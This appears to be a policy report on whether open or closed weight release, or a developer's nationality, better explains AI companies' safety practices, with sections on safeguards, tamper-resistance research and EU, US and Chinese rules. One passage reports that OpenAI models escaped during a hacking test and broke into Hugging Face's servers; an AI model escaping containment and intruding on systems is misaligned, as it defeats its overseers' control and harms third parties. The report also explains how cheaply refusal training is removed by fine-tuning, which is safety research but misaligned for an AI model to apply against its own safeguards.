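# Does Open or Closed Release Shape AI Developers' Safety Practice More Than Nationality?

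## The question, the developers and the terms

Companies that build large AI models differ a good deal in what they do about safety. Some test how much a new model could help hackers or makers of biological weapons, publish the results, and write down in advance which results would stop a release. Others do little of this, or do it without telling anyone. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found such differences between companies and between countries, and warned that one company may publish a model after minimal testing when another would think it too dangerous to release that way.

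People usually explain the differences by a developer's release mode or its nationality. Release mode is whether the developer lets anyone download its models or keeps them on servers it controls. A developer's nationality affects the laws and government pressure it faces. However, the two tend to go together. Most leading Chinese models come with downloadable parameters and several of the leading American ones do not, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026).

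The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If release mode drives safety practice, a government that restricts Chinese models because it thinks Chinese developers are careless would miss an American company that publishes equally capable weights, while restricting a Chinese company whose closed model runs behind filters and account checks. If nationality drives safety practice, rules on publishing weights would burden a careful open developer in Paris and miss a closed developer whose government requires no safety measures.

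### What the terms mean

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer runs or licenses, such as an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. "Open source" is a stricter term and seldom fits because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, developers who call a model open often withhold the training data or the full code.

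Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe release as a gradient from models nobody outside the company can use to models that are free to download under various licences. The most important step for safety is giving outsiders the weights, since the developer cannot take them back. In a staged release, a developer moves along the gradient in steps. For example, Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, offered its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services in October 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later.

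Release mode is a property of a model, and one company may use both open and closed release. Nationality means the country where a developer has its headquarters. The only unclear case is Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London but belongs to Google, so this report counts it as American.

Safety practice includes safeguards, evaluations and safety frameworks. Safeguards are protections against misuse. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights through training, which teaches the model to refuse requests such as help with a nerve agent. System-level safeguards, which include filters, monitoring and account bans, operate around the model on its host's computers. Evaluations are tests, and this report mostly concerns dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could give serious help with, say, a cyberattack. A safety framework is a published document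 in which a developer names the risks it tests for and says what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025 and described most risk management in the industry as still voluntary.

Release mode and nationality may well matter to different degrees for each of these practices. A developer in any country loses control of system-level safeguards when it publishes weights. It can still test its models, and arguably has more reason to do so beforehand, since a problem found after publication is found too late to withhold the weights. Whether a company writes a framework probably depends more on who is asking for one, though release mode has some influence there too. The common elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by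 METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, include measures to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights. A company that plans to publish its weights needs those measures only until release.

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is a good example of how uneven these activities can be within one developer. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that DeepSeek had hired, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reported that DeepSeek released a summary of its own risk-management policy a few days later, on 3 December. DeepSeek now has an outside evaluation and something close to a safety framework, which a year earlier one would have associated with American closed developers. Concordia's evaluators also found that the model's safeguards had improved substantially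 between the April and August versions, but they warned that malicious users with enough technical skill could get round the mechanisms behind the improvement.

### Twelve developers

The table sorts twelve leading developers by country and by how they release their strongest models, as of early December 2026. An entry in the last column means the company uses both modes.

| Developer | Country | Strongest models | Notable releases in the other mode |
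|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed | – |
| OpenAI | US | Closed | Open: gpt-oss-120b |
| Google DeepMind | US (office in London) | Closed | Open: Gemma |
| xAI | US | Closed | Open: older Grok models |
| Meta | US | Open until 2025 (Llama 4), mixed since | Both modes in 2026 |
| Mistral | France | Open: Mistral Large 3 | Closed: some mid-sized models |
| DeepSeek | China | Open: V4 series | – |
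| Moonshot | China | Open: Kimi K3.1 Pro | – |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Open: GLM-5.3 | – |
| Tencent | China | Open: Hunyuan series | – |
| Alibaba | China | Closed: Qwen4-Max | Open: Qwen3.8-Max and smaller Qwen models |
| ByteDance | China | Closed: Doubao series | Open: some smaller models |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only through their own services, and News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* contrasts them with Moonshot on this point. Meinhardt and colleagues recorded closed models from Google DeepMind and xAI at the top of ChatBot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, in December 2025. Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek says on its site that it follows an open-source approach, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published its flagship. Ding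 and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's place is less certain because it rests on a list of China's open developers that Meinhardt and colleagues made a year ago. The same list included ByteDance, although it offers its Doubao flagships only through its own services.

Alibaba is the hardest developer to classify. It kept its Max line closed from January 2025, publishing only smaller models, until it opened Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. The newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* treats that opening as the strategic shift. On this account, the closed release of Qwen4-Max in November is a return to Alibaba's usual practice after a single exception. This history complicates the contrast that Stan (2026) drew between Qwen4-Max and earlier Qwen flagships in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max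 without open weights*, which makes the decision look like the end of a long open tradition.

Two groups in the table have few members. Alibaba and ByteDance are the only Chinese companies with closed flagships. Meta is the only American company with a recent claim to be an open developer of flagship models, and the other American open models are sidelines. In December 2025, the highest-ranked of these on ChatBot Arena was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which ranked below 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories.

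Most of the evidence comes from these small groups. DeepSeek and Anthropic differ in both country and release mode, so comparing them cannot show which one matters. Qwen4-Max differs from DeepSeek's models in release mode but not in country. If Alibaba protects it in the ways OpenAI protects its models, that suggests release mode matters more; if Alibaba treats it much as DeepSeek treats its own models, that suggests nationality does. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b can be compared with the company's closed models, which keeps both country and company the same. Companies that switch release mode are also useful, such as Baidu, which published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 although its chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models.

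### Confounding, mediation and small numbers

Confounding means that two possible causes occur together, so a simple comparison cannot separate their effects. Excluding Meta, which is mixed, four of the five developers in the table with open flagships are Chinese, and four of the six with closed flagships are American. If the closed group does better on some measure of safety, the reason could be its closed weights or its mostly American membership.

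A raw comparison of developers does little to settle whether nationality or release mode matters more. None of the twelve companies with published safety policies in METR's 2025 comparison was Chinese, which suggests that nationality matters. But Mistral, an open developer from France, was also missing, which suggests that release mode matters. Meta was on the list in a year when it published the weights of its best models, which again suggests nationality. The inferences from Mistral and Meta each rest on one company.

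Mediation, in which one cause acts through another, is a different problem. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced plans for an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on overseas deployment under the draft. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so a company under such a rule might well decide to keep its best model closed. It would then host the model itself and could add filters and monitoring. In that case, nationality would have changed the safeguards by changing the release mode.

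An analyst who compares only closed developers with each other leaves out the effect nationality has through release mode, and so will underestimate nationality's overall effect. An analyst who ignores release mode will include that effect, but cannot say whether an open developer in the same country would behave differently from a closed one. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures nationality's effect apart from release mode, while the second measures its overall effect.

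The strength of the route is also uncertain. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that Chinese AI would be forced to close, but open releases have continued. He thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

The small number of companies also limits what a comparison can show. If experts graded the six Chinese developers on safety, the clearest possible result in favour of release mode would be for the two with closed flagships to rank above all four with open ones. But there are 15 ways to pick two companies out of six, so even if release mode had no bearing on the grades, this result would occur by chance one time in 15, or about 7%. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%. If a single open developer ranked above one of the two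 closed ones, the chance of a result at least that favourable would rise to two in 15, or about 13%.

The American companies add little evidence. Even if Meta is counted as open, it is the only open developer among five and would come last by luck one time in five. Multiplying the probabilities for the two countries gives one in 75, but that figure requires a perfect ordering in both. It also assumes that the companies are independent, but they copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and, within a country, respond to the same officials. Adding a third factor such as budget would divide the same dozen companies into even smaller groups. A ranking of developers can therefore suggest an answer, but a firmer one has to come from knowledge of how weights, laws and companies work.

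### Three positions

The argument that release mode matters more than nationality starts with the safeguards developers lose when they publish a model's weights. Others can then fine-tune away its refusals at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. The developer's system-level safeguards also stop applying once someone else hosts the model. American and Chinese developers that publish weights face the same losses and have to rely on protections that survive publication. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this by removing hacking material from the model's training data before publishing the weights. On this view, the apparent national difference is mostly a difference in what developers choose to publish, and a Chinese company that closed its models would have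 much the same safeguards as OpenAI.

Those who put nationality first argue that governments can compel companies to act, and that governments differ. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered Framework 2.0, the Chinese government's revised guidance on AI risk, to contain the first authoritative official discussion of the risks of open models. Disclosure has also differed by country. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for severe risks, and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such results. A company that releases open weights can still publish its test results.

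This side's best evidence comes from the autumn of 2026. Ding and Anderson describe Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba scaling back their models' offensive cyber abilities after the ministry's proposal. Alibaba did so even for Qwen4-Max, a closed model that it could have protected with filters alone, so open release does not obviously explain the choice. The timing weakens the argument, though, because Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the same month as the draft ban, and a developer has to settle its training data before announcing a model. Perhaps these companies were responding to earlier signals from Beijing, or to the same run of cyber incidents that alarmed American developers.

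A third group thinks both facts are proxies for something else. Capability is the obvious candidate. The leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Companies behind the frontier have weaker models to worry about. They also have a commercial reason to publish weights, since a free download can win users whom a second-best paid service would not. Money is another candidate, because testing takes staff and computing power, and US export controls make computing power scarce in China.

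DeepSeek's new policy explicitly ties how it releases a model to the model's capability. 程 describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each area of risk. If a model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish the weights. If it is at or above that level but short of the frontier, DeepSeek must first test it without guardrails, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee. If it is at the frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

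The other candidate is a company's own commitment, which may depend little on its country or its release mode. Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral offered only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further capability testing, while Meta had a full safety framework and then released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against it. Both companies were publishing weights at the time. If capability is the deciding factor, Chinese developers should withhold more weights as they catch up, even if Beijing changes no law. If commitment is the deciding factor, some should hold models back as they catch up while others publish equally strong ones.

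## How publishing a model's weights limits the safeguards available

The argument that release mode shapes safety practice more than nationality does rests on a technical fact that holds in any country. When a developer publishes a model's weights, model-level safeguards go with them, but system-level safeguards stay on the developer's servers. The remaining protection varies by safeguard.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
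|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Goes with the model, but others can undo it cheaply |
| Filtering of training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Goes with the model and costs more to undo |
| Training to resist tampering | In the weights | Goes with the model but gives way to modest retraining |
| Input and output classifiers | Around the model | Each host decides whether to use them |
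| Usage monitoring | Around the model | Covers only the developer's own service |
| Account bans | Around the model | Cover only the developer's own service |
| Vetted access | Around the model | Ends on the day of publication |
| Patching after release | Control of the running model | Reaches only people who want the new version |

### Filters, monitoring and access checks

Input and output classifiers are separate programs that read each request and each answer and block those that look dangerous. A developer can publish its classifiers along with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says this can be very valuable, but points out that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch the classifiers off.

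Safeguards can still apply to many users of open models. Flagship models need expensive hardware, so many people use open ones through a host, which may be a cloud company or the developer itself and can run whatever filters it likes. An ordinary customer may notice no difference from a closed model. But people with harmful plans have the most reason to avoid the filters, and with public weights they can pick a host that has none or rent computers and run the model themselves.

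Monitoring and account bans also fail once a model's weights are published. Closed developers can check who their customers are, search the traffic for misuse and close accounts that break the rules, because every request passes through their computers. Open developers can't do this for downloaded copies, which run on other people's computers. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle even to find out where open models have spread and what people do with them. Investigators could use substitutes such as watermarks hidden in the weights, or statistical tests of whether one model descends from another, to identify a model after an incident, but these would not have prevented it.

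Under vetted access, a developer gives a model only to people it has checked. This works well before publication, when a small group can look for problems, but it can't limit access once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues also discuss intermediate technical options, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers or locking the model to particular hardware. They find splitting the model slow, because the two parts have to exchange data constantly, and they expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche cases.

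### Why others can undo refusal training

During pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns language, facts and skills from trillions of words and pieces of words. The developer then trains it, much more briefly, to refuse dangerous requests. This later training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its earlier knowledge largely in place. Anyone with the weights can therefore remove the refusals with a small amount of further training.

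Researchers measure how well safeguards resist retraining by counting steps, each of which is one update of the weights. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps have consistently been enough to undo the leading methods of safety training, including "unlearning", which is meant to erase knowledge from a model. Other methods are designed specifically to resist tampering, and their inventors often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attacked those methods, the best held for only several hundred steps as of March 2026. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Thousands of text models retrained to remove their safeguards are already in circulation.

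Closed models share some of this weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying vulnerability. That is true of the safety training, but OpenAI still has safeguards that developers of open models lack. It can inspect the examples that customers submit, filter the altered model's answers and stop selling the service. Inspection is an imperfect check, because Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised training data as an unsolved problem.

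### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If others can always recover what a model knows, the developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*, working at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with texts related to biological threats removed. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents, and filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

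The filtered models did as well as the ordinary ones on general tests and far worse on questions about the removed subject. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. These were small models that lacked the final training given to commercial chatbots, and the tests were multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

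However carefully developers filter the training data, a model can still use a scientific paper on a subject it never learned if a user supplies the paper or the model finds it on the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a later treatment that scrambles the model's internal handling of a topic, helped against this, but nothing they tried withstood retraining and supplied documents together. They add that someone who can find the documents could also read them unaided, so the model might contribute little. I would not rely heavily on that argument for difficult material, because someone who can find a paper may not understand it.

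The 10,000 steps are also weaker protection than they sound. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the 2025 result at under $100, provided that the attacker has suitable training texts. Most of the remaining protection therefore depends on how hard those texts are to get. O'Brien and colleagues expected good data to be the main obstacle, and noted that the texts and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody has established how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

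Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text and which developers typically publish with open weights. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. These filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about the same on others, and the gap on viral proteins widened with model size. Between the smallest model and the largest, filtered models' predictions of the effects of mutations improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models' on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Further training restored the lost ability, using $47 to $79 of computing time in the most expensive case. The researchers still rate filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet developed for open weights.

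Data filtering may be somewhat more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless test case and found that dropping individual tokens did less collateral damage than dropping whole documents. In their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power. That figure measures how much the model failed to learn, not the cost of restoring the knowledge. In the protein models, that cost also rose with size, but from almost nothing to about $80, and the evidence conflicts on whether larger models need proportionally more retraining. Extending either trend to a frontier model is guesswork.

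With a newer method, one training run can supply both a full model for vetted customers and a reduced one for publication, whereas filtering the training data would need a separate run for each version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the software company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes adding small modules to a model and steering the training so that each one absorbs a single sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Deleting a module removes most of the model's knowledge of its subject. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the reduced models closely matched models trained on filtered data.

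The method also worked better than ordinary filtering when labels were missing. With half of the training data unlabelled, filtered models performed on the removed subjects as if they had received 85% of normal training, compared with 60% for the modular models. Even a good filter leaves this figure well above zero in small models, because general language skill carries over to every subject. However, the tampering test used only about half a million tokens of retraining data, and Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover part of the capability.

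All of these results concern knowledge. Filtering has done much less against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, which require no precise facts. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering, in OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective, and that nobody knows how well filtering works where harmful and useful skills overlap. Their example is hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the strongest results, which are on biology, are weak evidence of how well its safeguard will last.

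### A release that nobody can reverse

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, the existing copies would still work.

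An open developer can publish a corrected version, as DeepSeek did when it improved the safeguards of V4 Pro between April and August 2026, but anyone who downloaded the April weights can keep using them. The common comparison with open-source software fails here. Most users want software patches because the patches protect them, but a model's refusals protect other people from the user, so a user with bad intentions has good reason to keep the old version.

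If a flaw causes harm at a steady rate, a closed developer can end the harm by fixing the flaw, while the harm from an open model lasts until people stop using the model. A closed developer still cannot undo harm done before it noticed the flaw, and if someone steals its weights, it is in the same position as an open developer.

This is why testing before release should matter more for open weights. A closed developer can keep testing during the first weeks of service and add filters as problems appear. An open developer cannot do this after publishing the weights. It also has to test what the model can do after other people have altered it, which is harder. Casper and colleagues call for such tests, in which evaluators retrain the model first, and found them missing from the technical reports of most leading open models. The only exception they knew of was gpt-oss.

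### Predictions for safeguards, tests and frameworks

The prediction about safeguards is strong for open developers but weaker for closed ones. Open developers cannot enforce system-level safeguards, so they should look much alike on this point. Closed developers can enforce them but may still run weak filters or none, so they may differ widely, and nationality or a company's own commitment could account for the differences. If Alibaba turned out to protect Qwen4-Max poorly, it would still be true that publishing weights limits safeguards, but closing a model would look less valuable as a safety measure. Open developers can also be expected to put more of their effort into training data, where the protection lasts longest.

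Open developers have a stronger reason to test, but it is less certain that they will act on it. After a worrying result, a closed developer has several options, including adding filters and limiting access to fewer customers. An open developer can remove the capability, delay the release or withhold the weights. All three have drawbacks, and a company unwilling to do any of them might prefer not to test. It will also see little of the misuse that follows release. A finding that open developers test less than closed ones would therefore not be evidence of lower risk, since having fewer ways to respond and seeing less of the misuse make testing both more important and less rewarding.

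Publishing a model's weights neither technically prevents a developer from writing a safety framework nor pushes it to write one, but it should influence what the framework contains. A closed developer can promise to add monitoring when a model crosses a threshold. For an open developer's promise to be meaningful, it has to say when it will withhold the weights, as DeepSeek's December 2026 policy does.

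### The open letter of July 2026

This does not settle whether publishing weights makes the world less safe overall, which the American industry debated publicly in July 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, prompted the debate. It approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had built it by improperly distilling American models, which means training it on their outputs. Shepard and Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the Treasury secretary had raised the prospect of sanctions.

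On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed at the start, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Three days later, the trade news site PPC Land counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. The list passed 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's newsletter article *Cui Bono*.

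The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that the safety benefits of openness outweigh these problems. In their view, defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and outside researchers can examine open models, find flaws and build safeguards. They add that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a few closed providers become single points of failure.

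The argument about defenders gained an example that same month. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* describes how Hugging Face first tried to respond with a commercial provider's closed model, but its guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. The guardrails evidently could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. An open model that helps both does not solve that problem, but a closed provider could have solved it by arranging vetted access for security teams in time.

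The argument about outside scrutiny is sound but limited. Casper and colleagues, who stress the risks of open weights, also credit DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Scrutiny after publication improves the next model and gives outsiders a reliable picture of the current one, but the developer can no longer correct the flaws it reveals in existing copies.

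Gomes gives the signatories another argument, which is that restricting open models without a supervised alternative would push users towards informal channels and foreign providers that nobody can oversee. His evidence comes from related cases, such as AI chip smuggling after export controls and employees' use of AI tools that their companies forbid. These cases make the effect plausible but do not show how large it would be for open weights.

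Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought open models potentially carry a higher risk, because developers can hardly apply guardrails or monitor use, and cannot withdraw the weights. He also thought that banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

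Amodei disagrees with the letter about who gains more from wide access. The signatories expect defenders to gain more, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Cyber defenders can sometimes fix a vulnerability within hours, so both sides could be right about different fields. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions before release. He mentions the modular training research as one way open models might become safer.

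Amodei also links nationality and release mode to different dangers. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he says that whether the weights are public makes no difference to that danger. His second is misuse by criminals and terrorists, for which he says an open model's country of origin does not matter. His proposals separate the two less clearly, since he hopes that controls on chip exports to China will also slow the training of models beyond the reach of American law.

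Both sides had money at stake. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open models would raise sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Many of the other signatories build products on models that they would otherwise have to rent. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken Chinese competitors that threaten closed developers' business. Amodei denied this. AI Central points out that controls on chips and distillation protect the investment of companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic. Mandatory testing would also cost Anthropic money, but a company with a large testing programme can bear that cost more easily than a small rival.

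The four American developers in this report's table that have published weights all signed the letter, xAI through its parent company SpaceX. Anthropic, the fifth, has no notable open release and did not sign. Dependence on closed models does not explain who signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google rely on the same closed-model business as Anthropic.

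## What governments require, by country and by release mode

Nationality could shape safety practice mainly through law, because governments differ in how much they require developers to test their models or write safety frameworks. But these laws don't explain the differences between developers very well. Most binding rules apply to any company that serves a market, wherever it is based, and companies under the same rules have made quite different choices.

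| Rule | Whom it covers | Binding? | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Yes | Removes some paperwork |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | The same, for the most capable models | Yes | No exemption |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above a computing threshold, with more duties for large ones | Yes | No exemption |
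| US federal review | Developers that volunteer | No | Reportedly takes the model out of the review |
| White House accord | Six American companies | No | None |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in China | Yes | No exemption for public services |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Developers and users of AI in China | No | Discusses the risks, sets no duty |

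### The EU's exemption for open models

The AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their basic duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 53*, are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a developer outside the EU need not appoint a representative there for such a model, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to hold responsible for it.

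The exemption does not cover every open-weight model. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer may not charge for it. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's licence prohibited military use, so a model under a licence like that would probably not qualify.

A model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, gets no exemption from the documentation duties. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than the figure implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which matters for developers that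 get strong results from little computing power.

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the duties for these models, which are the same for open and closed developers. The provider must evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. In practice, an open developer has less to do to report incidents and prevent theft once it has published the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. The Code encourages their developers to focus on safeguards and documentation before release, and on warning the companies that build on the model.

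Publishing the weights can also count against a model. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a developer's release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards can influence systemic risk under the Act. A developer that took this seriously would have to do more before releasing a large open model than a closed competitor would.

The EU AI Act places few duties on people who modify open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Undoing a model's refusals takes only dozens of training steps, far below that threshold, so the duties stay with the original developer alone.

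### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models and requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, the EU's version of a safety framework. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must name who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk, and for checking that the arrangements work.

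Of the twelve developers in this report, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral as full signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. None of the six Chinese developers signed.

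Nationality predicts these signatures better than release mode does. Five of the twelve companies signed the safety chapter, all of them among the six non-Chinese companies. If nationality had no bearing on signing, all five signers would fall in that half less than 1% of the time. Leaving out Meta, four of the six companies with closed flagships signed, as did one of the five with open flagships. If release mode had no bearing on signing, a split at least this favourable to closed developers would occur about 18% of the time. Alibaba and ByteDance, the two Chinese companies with closed flagships, did not sign, and neither did the other four Chinese companies.

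These figures are based on the assumption that the companies decided separately, but the Chinese ones may well have shared a reason for not signing. They could have been under pressure from Beijing, or they could earn too little in Europe to see a benefit in signing. The second reason would have more to do with where they sell than with where they are based. A missing signature is also weak evidence about safety practice, since the Act still binds companies that don't sign the Code and only requires them to show compliance in another way.

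The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August its AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first binding requests for information. One set asked about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says that the replies from more than 30 companies concern safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and if it is right, the figure of 30 counts only companies that lacked adequate training-data summaries.

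Arab48 also reports that some of the requests went to Chinese companies, though the Commission has not named the recipients. If so, the Commission treats Chinese developers as bound by the Act. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both are closed developers and signatories, so signing did not exempt them from questioning.

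### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the American law that most directly requires the practices this report examines. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, provides the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Operations used in the developer's later fine-tuning count toward the total. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

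A large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer, large or not, has to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

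None of these duties depends on keeping the weights private. The law counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits publishing weights. Another clause requires a company to secure its "unreleased" weights, so the legislators evidently expected some companies to release theirs. The law does not count a risk from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, which makes it harder to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to one that is already public.

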